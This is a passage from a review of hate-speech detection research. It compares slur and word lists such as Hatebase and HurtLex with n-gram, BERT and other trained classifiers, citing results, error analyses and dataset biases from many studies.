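With characters, both algorithms had higher recall and about the same precision, as one would expect if characters mainly recover abusive words that a word model fails to recognise. The researchers read comments on which the two kinds of model disagreed and found that character models did best on altered spellings, such as mixtures of letters and digits. Some abuse escaped every model, usually because the abusive word was rare or the comment was subtle.

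Misspelling may not fully explain why characters do better than words. Their lead over words was 0.004 on Finance and 0.029 on News, although Nobata and colleagues describe Finance as noisier, which should have made characters more helpful there. On the Djuric comments, which also come from Yahoo Finance, the lead was 0.033. Nobody seems to have explained the difference. Mehdad and Tetreault expect the lead to depend on the community, since people who face little moderation have no reason to disguise their words.

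Word lists can also catch misspellings. Nobata and colleagues describe an earlier profanity detector that matched any word within a few keystrokes of a listed one, which let it catch spellings like "sh1t". But this method can also flag harmless words like "ship" and "shot", which are just as close.

### N-grams on tweets

Malmasi and Zampieri (2017), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, trained n-gram classifiers on 14,509 tweets labelled by Davidson and colleagues. This is a different set from the 25,000 tweets in Davidson and colleagues' own paper, and 16.5% of it is hate speech, compared with 5% of the larger set. Malmasi and Zampieri did not test a word list, but their results are useful because the classifiers had to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive, a distinction missing from the Yahoo labels.

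Runs of four characters were the best features, with an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 50.1% for labelling every tweet inoffensive. Single words did almost as well, at 77.5%. Pairs of words alone reached 73.8% and triples 67.4%, presumably because most triples are too rare to learn from. A model that combined all 5.5 million features did no better than single words.

The errors of the four-character model are concentrated in one place:

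| True label | Predicted hateful | Predicted offensive | Predicted inoffensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,050 | 1,113 | 236 |
| Offensive | 836 | 3,281 | 719 |
| Inoffensive | 52 | 222 | 7,000 |

When hateful and offensive tweets were counted as one class, the model found 87% of them with 96% precision, for an F1 of 0.91. For hateful tweets alone, recall was 44%, precision 54% and F1 only 0.48. The model labelled more hateful tweets as offensive than as hateful. Coarse and obscene words were strong signs of both classes, so they help detect abuse but do little to distinguish hateful tweets from offensive ones.

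In their 2018 paper, Malmasi and Zampieri raised the accuracy to 79.8% by training another classifier on the outputs of 16 simpler ones. This system did worse on hateful tweets, with an F1 of 0.45, because it found only 36% of them. Wrong labels may explain some of the errors. When Malmasi and Zampieri checked misclassified tweets by hand, they often agreed with the classifier. In other cases the label was right but the tweet's words didn't help the classifier, as with "Girls like you need to be 6 feet under", which it classified as inoffensive.

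### When the training set is small

A word list can outperform n-grams when there is little training data. Burnap and Williams collected tweets that mentioned Woolwich, the part of London where Islamist extremists murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013. Crowd workers labelled a random 2,000 of them. Removing the unclear cases left 1,901, of which 222 were offensive or antagonistic about race, ethnicity or religion. Classifiers given only terms from an online database of racial slurs reached an F1 of 0.76, while the best of the four algorithms reached 0.74 with word n-grams of up to five words. All four got the same result from the slurs, probably because each had learned much the same rule, which must have been close to checking whether a tweet contained a listed slur.

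*Us and them* (Burnap and Williams, 2016) added three more sets of about 1,800 to 1,900 tweets, on Barack Obama's re-election (race), the basketball player Jason Collins coming out as gay (sexual orientation) and the opening of the London Paralympics (disability). The hateful terms came from lists on Wikipedia. The table shows how many hateful tweets each kind of classifier found, with false alarms in brackets.

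| Subject of the hate | Hateful tweets | Found by word n-grams | Found by hateful terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 222 | 153 (38) | 147 (19) |
| Race | 70 | 38 (15) | 37 (3) |
| Sexual orientation | 183 | 76 (67) | 18 (0) |
| Disability | 51 | 31 (1) | 0 (0) |

On religion and race, the word lists found about as many hateful tweets as the n-grams, with far fewer false alarms. With 70 or 222 hateful examples, a classifier has little chance to learn which of 2,000 n-grams matter, and some harmless ones will seem linked to hate by chance, a problem that a list of slurs avoids.

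On the other two subjects, the list was nearly useless. Many of the tweets about the Paralympics mocked the athletes, and the features that identified them involved words such as "jokes" and "drunk". The list had no matching words, so the classifier labelled every tweet harmless. A classifier using n-grams learned to detect the mockery from only 51 examples, perhaps because people were repeating the same jokes.

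These sets are small, and the selection of tweets may have favored the word list. Burnap and Williams dropped every tweet on which fewer than 75% of the workers agreed. People probably agree more easily about a slur than about an insinuation, so the sets may underrepresent tweets that a list would miss.

The Yahoo study gives some idea of how much training data is enough. Nobata and colleagues trained their combined model on slices of only 20,000 consecutive comments and tested it on the next slice. On News, it scored roughly five points of F1 below the model trained on the main collection. On Finance, it scored 10 to 15 points below the models with more data. A likely reason is the number of abusive examples. Based on the shares Mishra and colleagues report for these later comments, an average News slice contains about 1,900 abusive comments and an average Finance slice about 700.

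An n-gram classifier trained on a few thousand examples can still do badly if the vocabulary changes. *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Perelló, Tomás and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple n-gram classifier entered in a competition to detect hate speech against women and immigrants on Twitter. In Spanish, with 4,600 training tweets, it came sixth of 40 systems by macro-F1 and beat more complex neural models. In English, with 9,100 training tweets, its macro-F1 fell from 71.5 on the development set, the tweets for trying out a system before the final test, to 48.0 on the test set. Its test accuracy was 50.0%, below the 57.9% for always choosing the more common label.

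Perelló and colleagues point to vocabulary as the reason for the classifier's weaker results on the test set. The training tweets contained 64.8% of the development set's vocabulary but only 54.8% of the test set's, and the classifier had no weights for the missing words. Averaged word embeddings held up better, with a macro-F1 of 56.9. The team didn't test a hate-word list on the same tweets, so their results don't show whether a list would have worked despite the change in vocabulary.

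## What do word lists wrongly flag, and what do they miss?

Most messages that word lists flag are not hate speech, and the lists miss much hate speech because it contains no listed word. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues measured how often a list flags messages wrongly by asking people to judge thousands of tweets it had picked out.

### 24,802 tweets with a listed word

The team searched Twitter for Hatebase terms and found tweets by 33,458 users. They downloaded everything these users had posted, 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, language that was only offensive, or neither. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets.

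| Label | Majority of raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Only offensive | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

(The published majority shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

If the aim is to remove all offensive language, Hatebase lookup has a precision of about 81% on these tweets, compared with 5% for hate speech alone. The 5% also depends on the raters, who mostly treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but words that demean women as only offensive. Many more of these tweets would have counted as hate speech under Waseem and Hovy's guidelines, where a sexist slur is enough to qualify.

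Davidson and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on n-grams of up to three words, along with parts of speech, readability, sentiment and counts of things like hashtags. Its precision on hate speech was 0.44, almost nine times that of lookup, but it missed 39% of the hateful tweets (a recall of 0.61). It wrongly labelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, but there were about 15 offensive tweets for every hateful one, so this produced roughly 940 false alarms, compared with some 760 hateful tweets correctly found. The final model was also trained on all the tweets before labelling those same tweets, so if the published scores come from that run, they overstate how well it would do on new tweets.

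The tweets the classifier rated most hateful tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. The hateful tweets it placed in the "neither" class mostly had no slurs or swear words, such as one saying that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to be alive in the United States. So a classifier that weighs every word can still fail on the messages that a list misses. Some of the apparent errors were the fault of the raters, who had labelled as hate speech a tweet that called curiosity a "b*tch" and another that objected to a sports team's racist name.

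Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to use a list choose a small one with high precision over a large one with high recall. They published a pruned version of Hatebase but give no scores for it. The advice makes most sense when a program removes posts automatically, because every false alarm then removes a post that isn't hate speech.

### Harmless uses of listed words

A list of only severe slurs still produces many false alarms. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected Reddit comments that contained one of three slurs, aimed at gay men, Black people and transgender people. Twenty raters, working in pairs, sorted 39,811 comments by how the writer used the slur. The researchers paired raters who differed as much as possible in sexuality, ethnicity and gender.

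| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Quotation, discussion, counter-speech, memories of abuse, sarcasm | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| Another meaning of the word | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% |

These shares do not represent Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included both forums that support the targeted groups and forums hostile to them. Not all the derogatory comments are hate speech, since that class also includes self-mockery and some sexual uses.

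**Ambiguous words.** About 96% of the comments that used a slur with another meaning involved the slur for transgender people. Car owners use the same word for a transmission, and skateboarders use it for a type of ramp. A list with this word would do badly on a car forum, but most of its flags would probably be right on a forum hostile to transgender people.

The slur for Black people has almost no other meaning, yet only 38% of the comments containing it were derogatory, compared with about 59% for each of the other two slurs. Nearly all the rest quoted, discussed or objected to the word, so a list of only unambiguous words would still wrongly flag many comments.

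Most of the flagged tweets in the Hatebase sample are casual swearing. People swear about their friends, partners and bad luck, and teenagers use homophobic slurs while they play video games. The classifier also mistook some tweets of rap lyrics for hate speech.

**Quotation and counter-speech.** Someone who tells another user that a word is a slur usually has to write the word, as does someone who describes being called it in the street. A word list flags both, along with the abuser. Learned models can make the same mistake. Kurrek and colleagues ran 100 random comments of each type through Perspective, a widely used classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Comments that quoted or discussed slurs, and comments that reclaimed them, scored as high as derogatory ones. A comment that called another user ignorant for using a slur scored 0.953, and one that recalled a homophobic insult from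 a stranger scored 0.889.

Counter-speech can itself be abusive. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet that attacked someone for racism and called him a homophobic slur, and a moderator might reasonably remove that tweet.

Many African Americans use the "-a" spelling of the N-word in everyday conversation, so any list that includes it will flag them more often than other people, whatever they are talking about. The tweets that the 2017 classifier mistook for racist abuse usually contained that spelling. Training on labelled messages doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Kurrek and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 and 2020 in which classifiers were more likely to call a text abusive if it was in African American English. One of their examples is "I saw his ass yesterday", which just means "I saw him yesterday".

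### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard even for people to recognise. In Kurrek and colleagues' study, the two raters disagreed on 68% of the comments finally labelled reclaimed, but on only 9% of those labelled derogatory. The researchers also rechecked 100 comments that raters had labelled derogatory, all from a forum where transgender people parody discussions about themselves. After reading each writer's history and the whole thread, they changed 44 of the labels. A program that processes one comment at a time lacks this context.

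*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a competition at an Italian series of language-technology contests. The organisers gathered 4,983 posts in three languages by searching for words about LGBTQ+ people, some of them from HurtLex, and then for words such as "pride" and "rainbow". Five native speakers judged whether each post used its terms in a reclaimed way, and nineteen teams entered programs to predict the majority's answer. The table gives macro-F1 for predictions made from the text alone. The baseline is a BERT-type model that the organisers trained, and alpha measures the raters' agreement, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

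| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Alpha | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.873 | 0.898 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.576 | 0.642 |

The macro-F1 scores overstate how well systems detect reclaimed posts, because most posts are easy negatives. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 in English, close to the best entry. Their F1 on the reclaimed posts alone was 0.31 in English, compared with 0.81 in Italian and 0.52 in Spanish. Their English precision and recall correspond to finding 19 of 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelling 45 other posts as reclaimed.

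The English labels are doubtful, though. An alpha of 0.16 means the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. One of the organisers' examples of a reclaimed post is by someone who uses the slur for transgender people only when working on cars. In Kurrek and colleagues' scheme, that would be another meaning of the word, or a comment about it. A classifier can't learn a distinction well from labels that blur it. The negative class also includes posts that use "gay" or "trans" neutrally, so the competition doesn't directly measure whether a program can tell friendly uses of a slur from hateful ones.

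Italian was easier partly because the form of the word helps show whether a slur is reclaimed. In the test posts, a variant spelling of the main slur for gay men appeared 32 times, always reclaimed. The feminine form was reclaimed in 12 of 15 posts, and the ordinary masculine form in 43 of 148. A trained lexicon could use this difference if it listed each form separately.

For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the writers' profile texts, which might show whether a writer belongs to the group a slur targets and so could be reclaiming it. More than half of the entries that teams submitted both with and without the profiles did worse with them, and the biggest gain was about 0.03. Several teams blamed generic profiles ("Music lover", "Madrid"), which don't indicate group membership.

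The best English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial LLM, and added information about possible reclaimed terms to its instructions. No other team classified posts with a commercial LLM, so the competition provides little evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

### Hate without a listed word

Estimates of how much hate speech contains no slur or swear word vary because researchers collect messages differently and count different words. The lowest comes from Kwok and Wang's 2013 paper *Locate the Hate*, which describes a classifier for racist tweets against Black people that was right 76% of the time. Davidson and colleagues cite the paper as finding that 86% of racist tweets were called racist because of offensive words, while other papers give the figure as 83%. That leaves about one in six or seven that was called racist for some other reason. These judgements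 were unreliable, since raters of different races agreed on only 33% of the tweets.

Burnap and Williams's slur-only classifiers missed about a third of the hateful tweets on the Woolwich murder, and more than half of the hateful tweets in the THOS dataset contain no offensive language. Neither figure applies to hate speech in general.

*A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of hateful comments from a Reddit forum devoted to hatred of Black people. One comment, "Are they going to burn their own town again? Yawn.", names no group, so readers need to know the forum or the news at the time to see whom it attacks. Another called Black people animals through a remark about animal behaviour. A third joked about the gas chambers in an imitation Yiddish accent.

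Hate speech can also be calm and correctly spelled. Davidson and colleagues' classifier caught one of the tweets their raters had missed, which argued that white people need guns to defend themselves from "subhuman trash". In this kind of writing, the argument is hostile but each word could appear in a newspaper.

People with a reputation to lose have a reason to avoid overt racism. *Machines Do See Color* (2024), which sorts tweets from Ecuador into non-racist, covertly racist and overtly racist ones, notes that society punishes overt racism more than covert racism. It found that verified accounts, which belonged to politicians and news organisations, neither wrote nor shared overtly racist tweets. A list of slurs would find nothing in the most influential accounts, even if they posted covert racism. Anyone who counted slurs to study where racism comes from would mainly see less prominent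 users.

Some new spellings are meant to mock people rather than to dodge a filter. A comment from the hateful forum in Saleem and colleagues' study used "rayciss", which parodies an accent and is unlikely to be on any list.

### When a list chooses the training data

Many learned models have inherited the blind spots of word lists, because researchers used lists to collect the messages that the models learned from. Such a dataset can't show how much hate speech the list missed, and it can't show how much the learned model would miss either. The model's recall on a whole platform would be

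R = s × R(listed) + (1 − s) × R(unlisted),

where s is the share of hateful messages that contain a listed term, R(listed) is the model's recall on those, and R(unlisted) is its recall on the others. A dataset built from a keyword search can only supply R(listed). For Davidson and colleagues that was 0.61. Suppose that s is 0.45, which is roughly the share of hateful THOS tweets that contain offensive language, and that the model finds a tenth of the rest. Then R is 0.27 + 0.06, or about 0.33, and nothing in the dataset would reveal it.

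The model probably does badly on the unlisted messages because it has seen so few. In the Hatebase sample, a hateful tweet without a slur could get in only if it contained one of the list's ambiguous words. Preferring a small, precise list is therefore a bad rule for collecting data. A pruned list would have wasted less of the raters' time on harmless tweets, but it would also have removed most of the implicit abuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend looking for hateful training data that doesn't depend on particular keywords.

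Collecting tweets by search also ties hate speech to whatever people were discussing at the time. According to Kurrek and colleagues, Wiegand and two co-authors found in 2019 that the words most strongly associated with abuse in Waseem and Hovy's 16,000 tweets included "football", "announcer" and "sport". Presumably many of the sexist tweets were about women who commentate on football, so a model trained on this dataset could wrongly flag ordinary posts about sport.

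Random sampling would avoid these problems, but hate speech is so rare that it is seldom practical. Gao and Huang describe some alternatives in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017). Only 10% of the Yahoo comments that Djuric and colleagues used were randomly sampled, and the rest had been tagged by users and editors. Kwok and Wang built a balanced set of about 24,500 tweets from selected Twitter accounts. Messages collected in these ways can include abuse without slurs, but they come from unusual settings. A classifier may learn features of the setting, such as the favourite topics of a few accounts, and treat them as signs of hate.

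Burnap and Williams searched for tweets containing the place name "woolwich" in the two weeks after the terrorist murder there, so their sample could include hate speech made of ordinary words. About 12% of the labelled tweets were hateful, more than twice the share in the Hatebase sample. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference to their own stricter definition, but the murder probably also prompted more hatred than usual. However, the sample covers only one subject over two weeks.

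Kurrek and colleagues kept the keyword search but chose the forums to get a wider range of uses of slurs. A model trained on their dataset can learn that a slur is sometimes harmless, but it can't learn anything about hate speech without slurs, since every comment contains one.

### Learning from hateful communities

Instead of using keywords or human labels, Saleem and colleagues treated every comment in a forum devoted to hating a group as hateful, and random comments from the rest of Reddit as not hateful. They used forums hostile to Black people (about 351,000 comments), fat people (about 1.58 million) and women (about 51,500).

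They first showed why keywords would struggle. For each target, they picked the most characteristic words of a hateful forum and of a forum that supports the same group. They then measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The index was 0.28 for the forums about Black people and 0.50 for those about women. It reached 0.76 for the forums about fat people, because both sides talk about weight, calories and diets.

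Then they trained a logistic regression on single words from the hateful forums. For comparison, they trained the same algorithm on comments labeled by keyword, treating comments with a keyword as hateful and comments without one as harmless. They picked 30 keywords per target in three ways. They then tested how well both kinds of model could distinguish comments by hateful communities from other comments on Reddit, on the similar site Voat, and on independent web forums.

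| Test data (F1) | Target | Trained on communities | Best of three trained on keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Black people | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reddit | Fat people | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Reddit | Women | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Voat | Black people | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Voat | Fat people | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Voat | Women | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Web forums | Black people | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Web forums | Women | 0.75 | 0.78 |

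Saleem and colleagues write that training on communities worked better in every case, but keywords did slightly better on the web forum hostile to women. The comparison also favours the community method, because the test counts a comment as hateful if it comes from a hateful community. That is what the community method learned to predict, while the keyword models learned to predict the presence of a keyword. The keywords were poor, too. One set came from the word analysis described earlier, whose top words for the hateful forums included "time", "work" and "year", which don't belong on a list of slurs. The results are therefore weak evidence against a carefully made list.

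These tests used equal numbers of hateful and other comments, unlike a real platform. Saleem and colleagues report similar preliminary results with 10, 100 and 1,000 other comments for each hateful one, but similar precision is hard to believe. The model for hate speech against Black people had a precision of 87% and a recall of 73% in the balanced test, so it wrongly flagged about 11% of the other comments. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 6% with 100 other comments for each hateful one.

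When the researchers read that model's errors, they found that most of the apparent misses were ordinary chat between members of the hateful forum, such as complaints about Reddit's rules, so the model had correctly left them unflagged. Some of the apparent false alarms were racist comments from elsewhere on Reddit, but more were harmless, probably because the model had been trained on such off-topic chat.

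Models trained on hate speech against one group also detected hate speech against other groups poorly. When Saleem and colleagues tested each model on the forums about the other two groups, F1 fell to between 0.32 and 0.51, mainly because recall was only 0.22 to 0.41.

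## Does adding a word list to a trained model improve it?

Adding a word list to a trained model usually raises F1 by about half a point (on a scale of 100), which is often too little to distinguish from chance. Gains are larger when the model has very little training data or has to classify messages from a different source than the one it learned from. In the best-known result, the combined model of Nobata and colleagues beat n-grams by five to seven points on two collections, but the study doesn't show how much of that gain came from the word list.

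### Ways to feed a list to a model

A lookup program using HurtLex would flag the invented message "The politician ate a potato", because the list includes "politician" under professions and "potato" under plants. A trained model can use the same two matches as an added feature, in several forms.

The simplest form is a count of matches, here 2, which gives "potato" the same weight as a severe slur. A category vector keeps more information, with one number for each of HurtLex's 17 categories. This message gets a 1 for professions, a 1 for plants and fifteen zeros. The model can then learn a high weight for ethnic slurs and a low one for plants.

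The model can also receive the matches word by word, as a row of 17 numbers for each word. The row for "politician" has a 1 for professions, the row for "potato" has a 1 for plants, and the row for "ate" has only zeros. A recurrent network such as an LSTM processes the rows in order, so it can learn from the positions of the listed words. *HurtBERT* (Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2020) tests both the category vector and the word-by-word version alongside BERT.

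Developers can instead add listed words to a transformer's vocabulary, as Desai and colleagues did with BERT. The new words' vectors are not pretrained, so the model can learn useful vectors for them only from labelled messages that contain those words.

Finally, researchers can use a list to change the word vectors. Retrofitting moves the vectors of related words closer together before training starts. Koufakou et al. (2020) retrofitted English, Hindi and Bengali vectors to HurtLex for a competition on detecting aggression. Their systems ranked near the middle, and the improvements were clearest for misogynistic aggression.

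### What a count adds to n-grams

An n-gram classifier such as logistic regression already has a weight for every word in its training data. Let x_j be the number of times word j occurs in a message, and let c be the number of listed words in it. With the count as an added feature of weight v, the score is

z = b + Σ w_j x_j + v c.

Since c is the sum of x_j over the listed words, the classifier without the count could produce the same score by raising the weight of every listed word by v. The count therefore adds nothing if all the listed words occurred often in the training data.

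Adding the word-list count can change the prediction when a listed word is missing from the training data. Suppose that "toerag" is on the list but in none of the labelled messages, and that b = −2 and v = 2.5. If "toerag" is the only word that matters in a message, the n-gram classifier gives z = −2 and a probability of 0.12. Adding the count raises z to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62.

Training will often produce a sizeable v, because most classifiers pay a penalty for large weights, commonly the sum of their squares. If k listed words should all have a total weight of a, the penalty v² + k(a − v)² is smallest at

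v = a k / (k + 1).

With 100 such words, the count carries more than 99% of the weight, and listed words that never occurred in training get that weight too. If the words deserve different weights, the count's weight v is close to their average, so a list full of words like "yellow" gives the unseen words very little weight.

Words are often missing from the training data. Schmidt and Wiegand point out that n-grams work only if the predictive words occur in both the training and the test data, which is a problem with texts as short as tweets. Many systems also drop rare n-grams, so a slur that occurs three times in the training data may get no weight. But character n-grams and pretrained vectors already cover some unseen words, so a list adds less.

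### The combined model of Nobata and colleagues

Nobata and colleagues combined all their features in one model and compared it with their best single kind of feature, character n-grams.

| Comments | Character n-grams (F1) | All features (F1) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.726 | 0.795 | 6.9 |
| News | 0.769 | 0.817 | 4.8 |
| Djuric comments | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.9 |

People often take this as evidence that extra features, including word lists, improve on n-grams. Schmidt and Wiegand cite it for the claim that n-grams do better in combination with other features, which is correct but doesn't show that the word list helped. The count of blacklisted words was only one of 13 style counts, and the combined model also had word n-grams, grammatical links and three kinds of vectors, any of which could explain the gain. Nobata and colleagues never removed only the blacklist count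 to measure its effect on the score. Schmidt and Wiegand similarly complain that most papers never tested the effect of grammatical links separately.

The gain also nearly disappears on the Djuric comments, where the combined model found about 1,500 fewer abusive comments than character n-grams did and raised about 3,800 fewer false alarms. That might be a good trade-off for a moderator, but the list of insults probably didn't cause it, since such a list would probably make the model flag more comments.

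### Other hand-made features

Some evidence suggests that features like these matter little. Robinson, Zhang and Tepper (*Hate Speech Detection on Twitter*, 2018) added features such as the number of emoji and the share of misspelled words to those of Davidson and colleagues. They then selected the important features using a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to exactly zero. On seven sets of tweets, this discarded at least 94% of the features. With the original features, it also raised micro-F1, which here equals accuracy, by one to nine points.

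Almost all the features in such a model are n-grams, so almost all the discarded ones must have been n-grams too, and the 94% figure shows little about hand-made features. Selection removed the counts of mentions and hashtags and both readability scores on all seven sets but kept some word n-grams on every one, which is more informative. After selection, the models with the extra features scored between one point lower and three points higher than those without. No hate-word list was among the features, so this is only indirect evidence about lists.

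Lists of positive and negative words have been tested more directly. *HierSentNet* (2024) added scores from VADER, a program that uses such a list to rate the mood of a text, to classifiers for the Davidson tweets. In the models that gave extra weight to rare classes, macro-F1 changed by −0.6 to 0.0 points, and no change in the F1 for hate speech was significant. The average VADER score was −0.35 for hateful tweets, −0.29 for offensive ones and +0.09 for the rest. The scores therefore separate abusive from harmless tweets, which a classifier can already do from the words, but hardly separate hateful from offensive ones. On another dataset, HateXplain, two logistic regression models gained 0.8 and 1.8 points.

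Koufakou and Scott (2020), in *Lexicon-Enhancement of Embedding-based Approaches Towards the Detection of Abusive Language*, also found no improvement from sentiment lists. They averaged ten runs of a neural network on 115,841 Wikipedia comments, 12.3% of which contained a personal attack. The network's macro-F1 was 90.1 without a list and between 85.7 and 90.0 with four sentiment lists, depending on how they added the lists to the network.

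A different kind of list, a database of English paraphrases, helped a lot. When Koufakou and Scott retrofitted the word vectors to it, macro-F1 rose to 94.3. Retrofitting moved "moron", whose nearest neighbour had been "oxymoron", much closer to "idiot". The database covered 67.5% of the words in the comments, compared with 3% to 39% for the sentiment lists. But it isn't a hate-word list, and its benefit comes from information about ordinary words as well as insults.

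### HurtLex with simpler models

Pamungkas and Patti (2019), in *Cross-domain and Cross-lingual Abusive Language Detection*, isolated the effect of HurtLex by training a support vector machine on single words and an LSTM on word vectors, each with and without HurtLex's 17 categories. They trained the models on each of four English tweet datasets, tested them on all four, and measured F1 for the abusive class.

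When the training and test tweets came from the same dataset, adding the HurtLex word list changed F1 by an average of 0.1 points for the support vector machine and 0.0 for the LSTM. When they came from different datasets, the average gains were 1.3 and 3.4 points, and each model improved in ten of the twelve pairings. The LSTM's recall rose in ten of those pairings, while its precision fell in nine. This pattern is consistent with the list supplying insults that the training tweets lacked.

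The models still did badly on unfamiliar tweets. An LSTM trained on HatEval, a dataset about women and immigrants, scored 0.299 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets without HurtLex and 0.374 with it. An LSTM trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.766 without HurtLex.

Results across languages were less consistent. Pamungkas and Patti trained models on one language and tested them on another, using Google Translate to provide each message in both languages. Adding HurtLex raised F1 in seven of the twelve pairings where the topic also changed, with effects ranging from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 16.3. One reason a list might help is that translation can lose insults. Google Translate turned "hoe" in an English tweet into the Spanish word for the garden tool, but the model also received the HurtLex matches for the original tweet.

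*Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) used HurtLex in a method that generates extra training examples for a multilingual BERT. On one of its test sets, F1 rose by 0.1 to 2.6 points in six of seven languages and fell by 3.3 points in English.

### Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese

Pamungkas and colleagues gave six kinds of model an extra input, the number of matches with their new lists. Four of the models used runs of one to three words, and the other two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and the similar GRU. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model gained or lost.

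| Dataset | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian tweets (13,169) | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Instagram posts (572) | −0.1 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +3.4 | +18.4 | +21.0 |
| Javanese tweets (9,452) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +5.6 |
| Sundanese tweets (8,180) | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
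| News comments | +0.1 | +4.3 | +1.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Pamungkas and colleagues call the improvements remarkable, especially for the languages with few resources. The median of the 30 changes is about half a point, and the paper has no significance tests.

The two linear models, the support vector machine and logistic regression, barely changed in most cases, as expected from the arithmetic above. The decision tree improved on every dataset. A tree checks one feature at a time, so it would need a separate check for each insult, while the count lets it check for all of them at once.

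The large gains on Instagram came from models that did no better than chance without the list. With only about 400 training posts, half of them hateful, the LSTM and GRU scored 0.458 and 0.462 without the list and 0.642 and 0.672 with it. Both still scored below plain logistic regression, which reached 0.750 without the list. On the news comments, the LSTM labelled everything as harmless with or without the list.

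A developer would pick the best model for each dataset, and adding a word list hardly changed the best score. With a list, it was between 1.3 points lower and 0.5 points higher than without one.

### HurtLex with BERT

Koufakou and colleagues ran the most thorough test with a transformer. They trained BERT on six sets of tweets and tested each model on eight test sets, with five runs per combination. They reduced all the labels to abusive or not abusive. The table compares plain BERT with the word-by-word version of HurtBERT.

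| Training tweets | BERT, same dataset (macro-F1) | HurtBERT, same dataset (macro-F1) | Average change over all eight test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.659 | 0.686 | +0.2 |
| Davidson | 0.908 | 0.907 | +0.5 |
| Founta | 0.916 | 0.913 | +0.8 |
| HatEval | 0.533 | 0.562 | 0.0 |
| OLID | 0.739 | 0.747 | +0.6 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.836 | 0.838 | +2.3 |

Across the 48 combinations, HurtBERT did better than BERT in 30, worse in 15 and the same in three. The median gain was 0.5 points and the average was 0.7. More than half of the total gain came from the models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which improved on every test set. The abusive tweets in that dataset are specifically racist or sexist, so it may have lacked many of the insults in the other sets. The version of HurtBERT with the category vector gained only 0.1 points on average.

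Koufakou and colleagues ran no significance test. Scores for the same combination typically had a standard deviation of just under 2 points between runs, or about 3 points on AbuseEval, so most of the gains are within that variation. HurtBERT also has layers that plain BERT lacks. A version with the same layers and a list of random words would have shown whether the improvement comes from the insults.

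Among tweets that BERT got wrong and HurtBERT got right, the researchers found many harmless uses of a common slur for women. In one, the writer praised someone for saying "women" instead. They suggest that HurtLex stabilises how the model represents such words. This is possible, although HurtLex assigns a word the same categories whether its use is harmless or hateful. They don't say how often HurtBERT made the opposite mistake, so the examples may not be typical.

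### New words in BERT's vocabulary

Desai and colleagues combined their vocabulary additions with training on fewer tweets. They ranked the Davidson training tweets by the TF-IDF scores of the words in them and kept only the highest-ranked tweets. They report accuracy with and without the added words for four of the reduced training-set sizes.

| Share of training tweets kept | Accuracy without new words | Accuracy with new words | Extra test tweets correct |
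|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.13% | 96.45% | 16 |
| 70% | 96.31% | 96.37% | 3 |
| 60% | 95.80% | 96.35% | 27 |
| 50% | 95.50% | 95.86% | 18 |

All four differences favour the new words but are tiny. Plain BERT reached 96.27% when trained on all the tweets, as most developers would train it, but Desai and colleagues didn't test the new words with the full training set. They took some of the words from the dataset itself, and if they used the test tweets for this, the comparison is slightly biased towards the larger vocabulary. Merging hate speech with offensive language also made the task easy.

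### Letting a second classifier vote

In *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection by Reducing the False Positive Rate*, Markov and Daelemans (2021) left the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, unchanged and added a hate-word list to a separate support vector machine. The support vector machine also used features including parts of speech, function words and words that express emotions. Each message was classified by a majority vote of the three models. The data were Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people (FRENK) and tweets (OLID).

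| Training data | Test data | Better transformer (macro-F1) | Vote (macro-F1) | Harmless messages flagged by BERT | By RoBERTa | By the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRENK | FRENK | 78.5 | 79.7 | 15.6% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| OLID | OLID | 82.2 | 83.2 | 9.7% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
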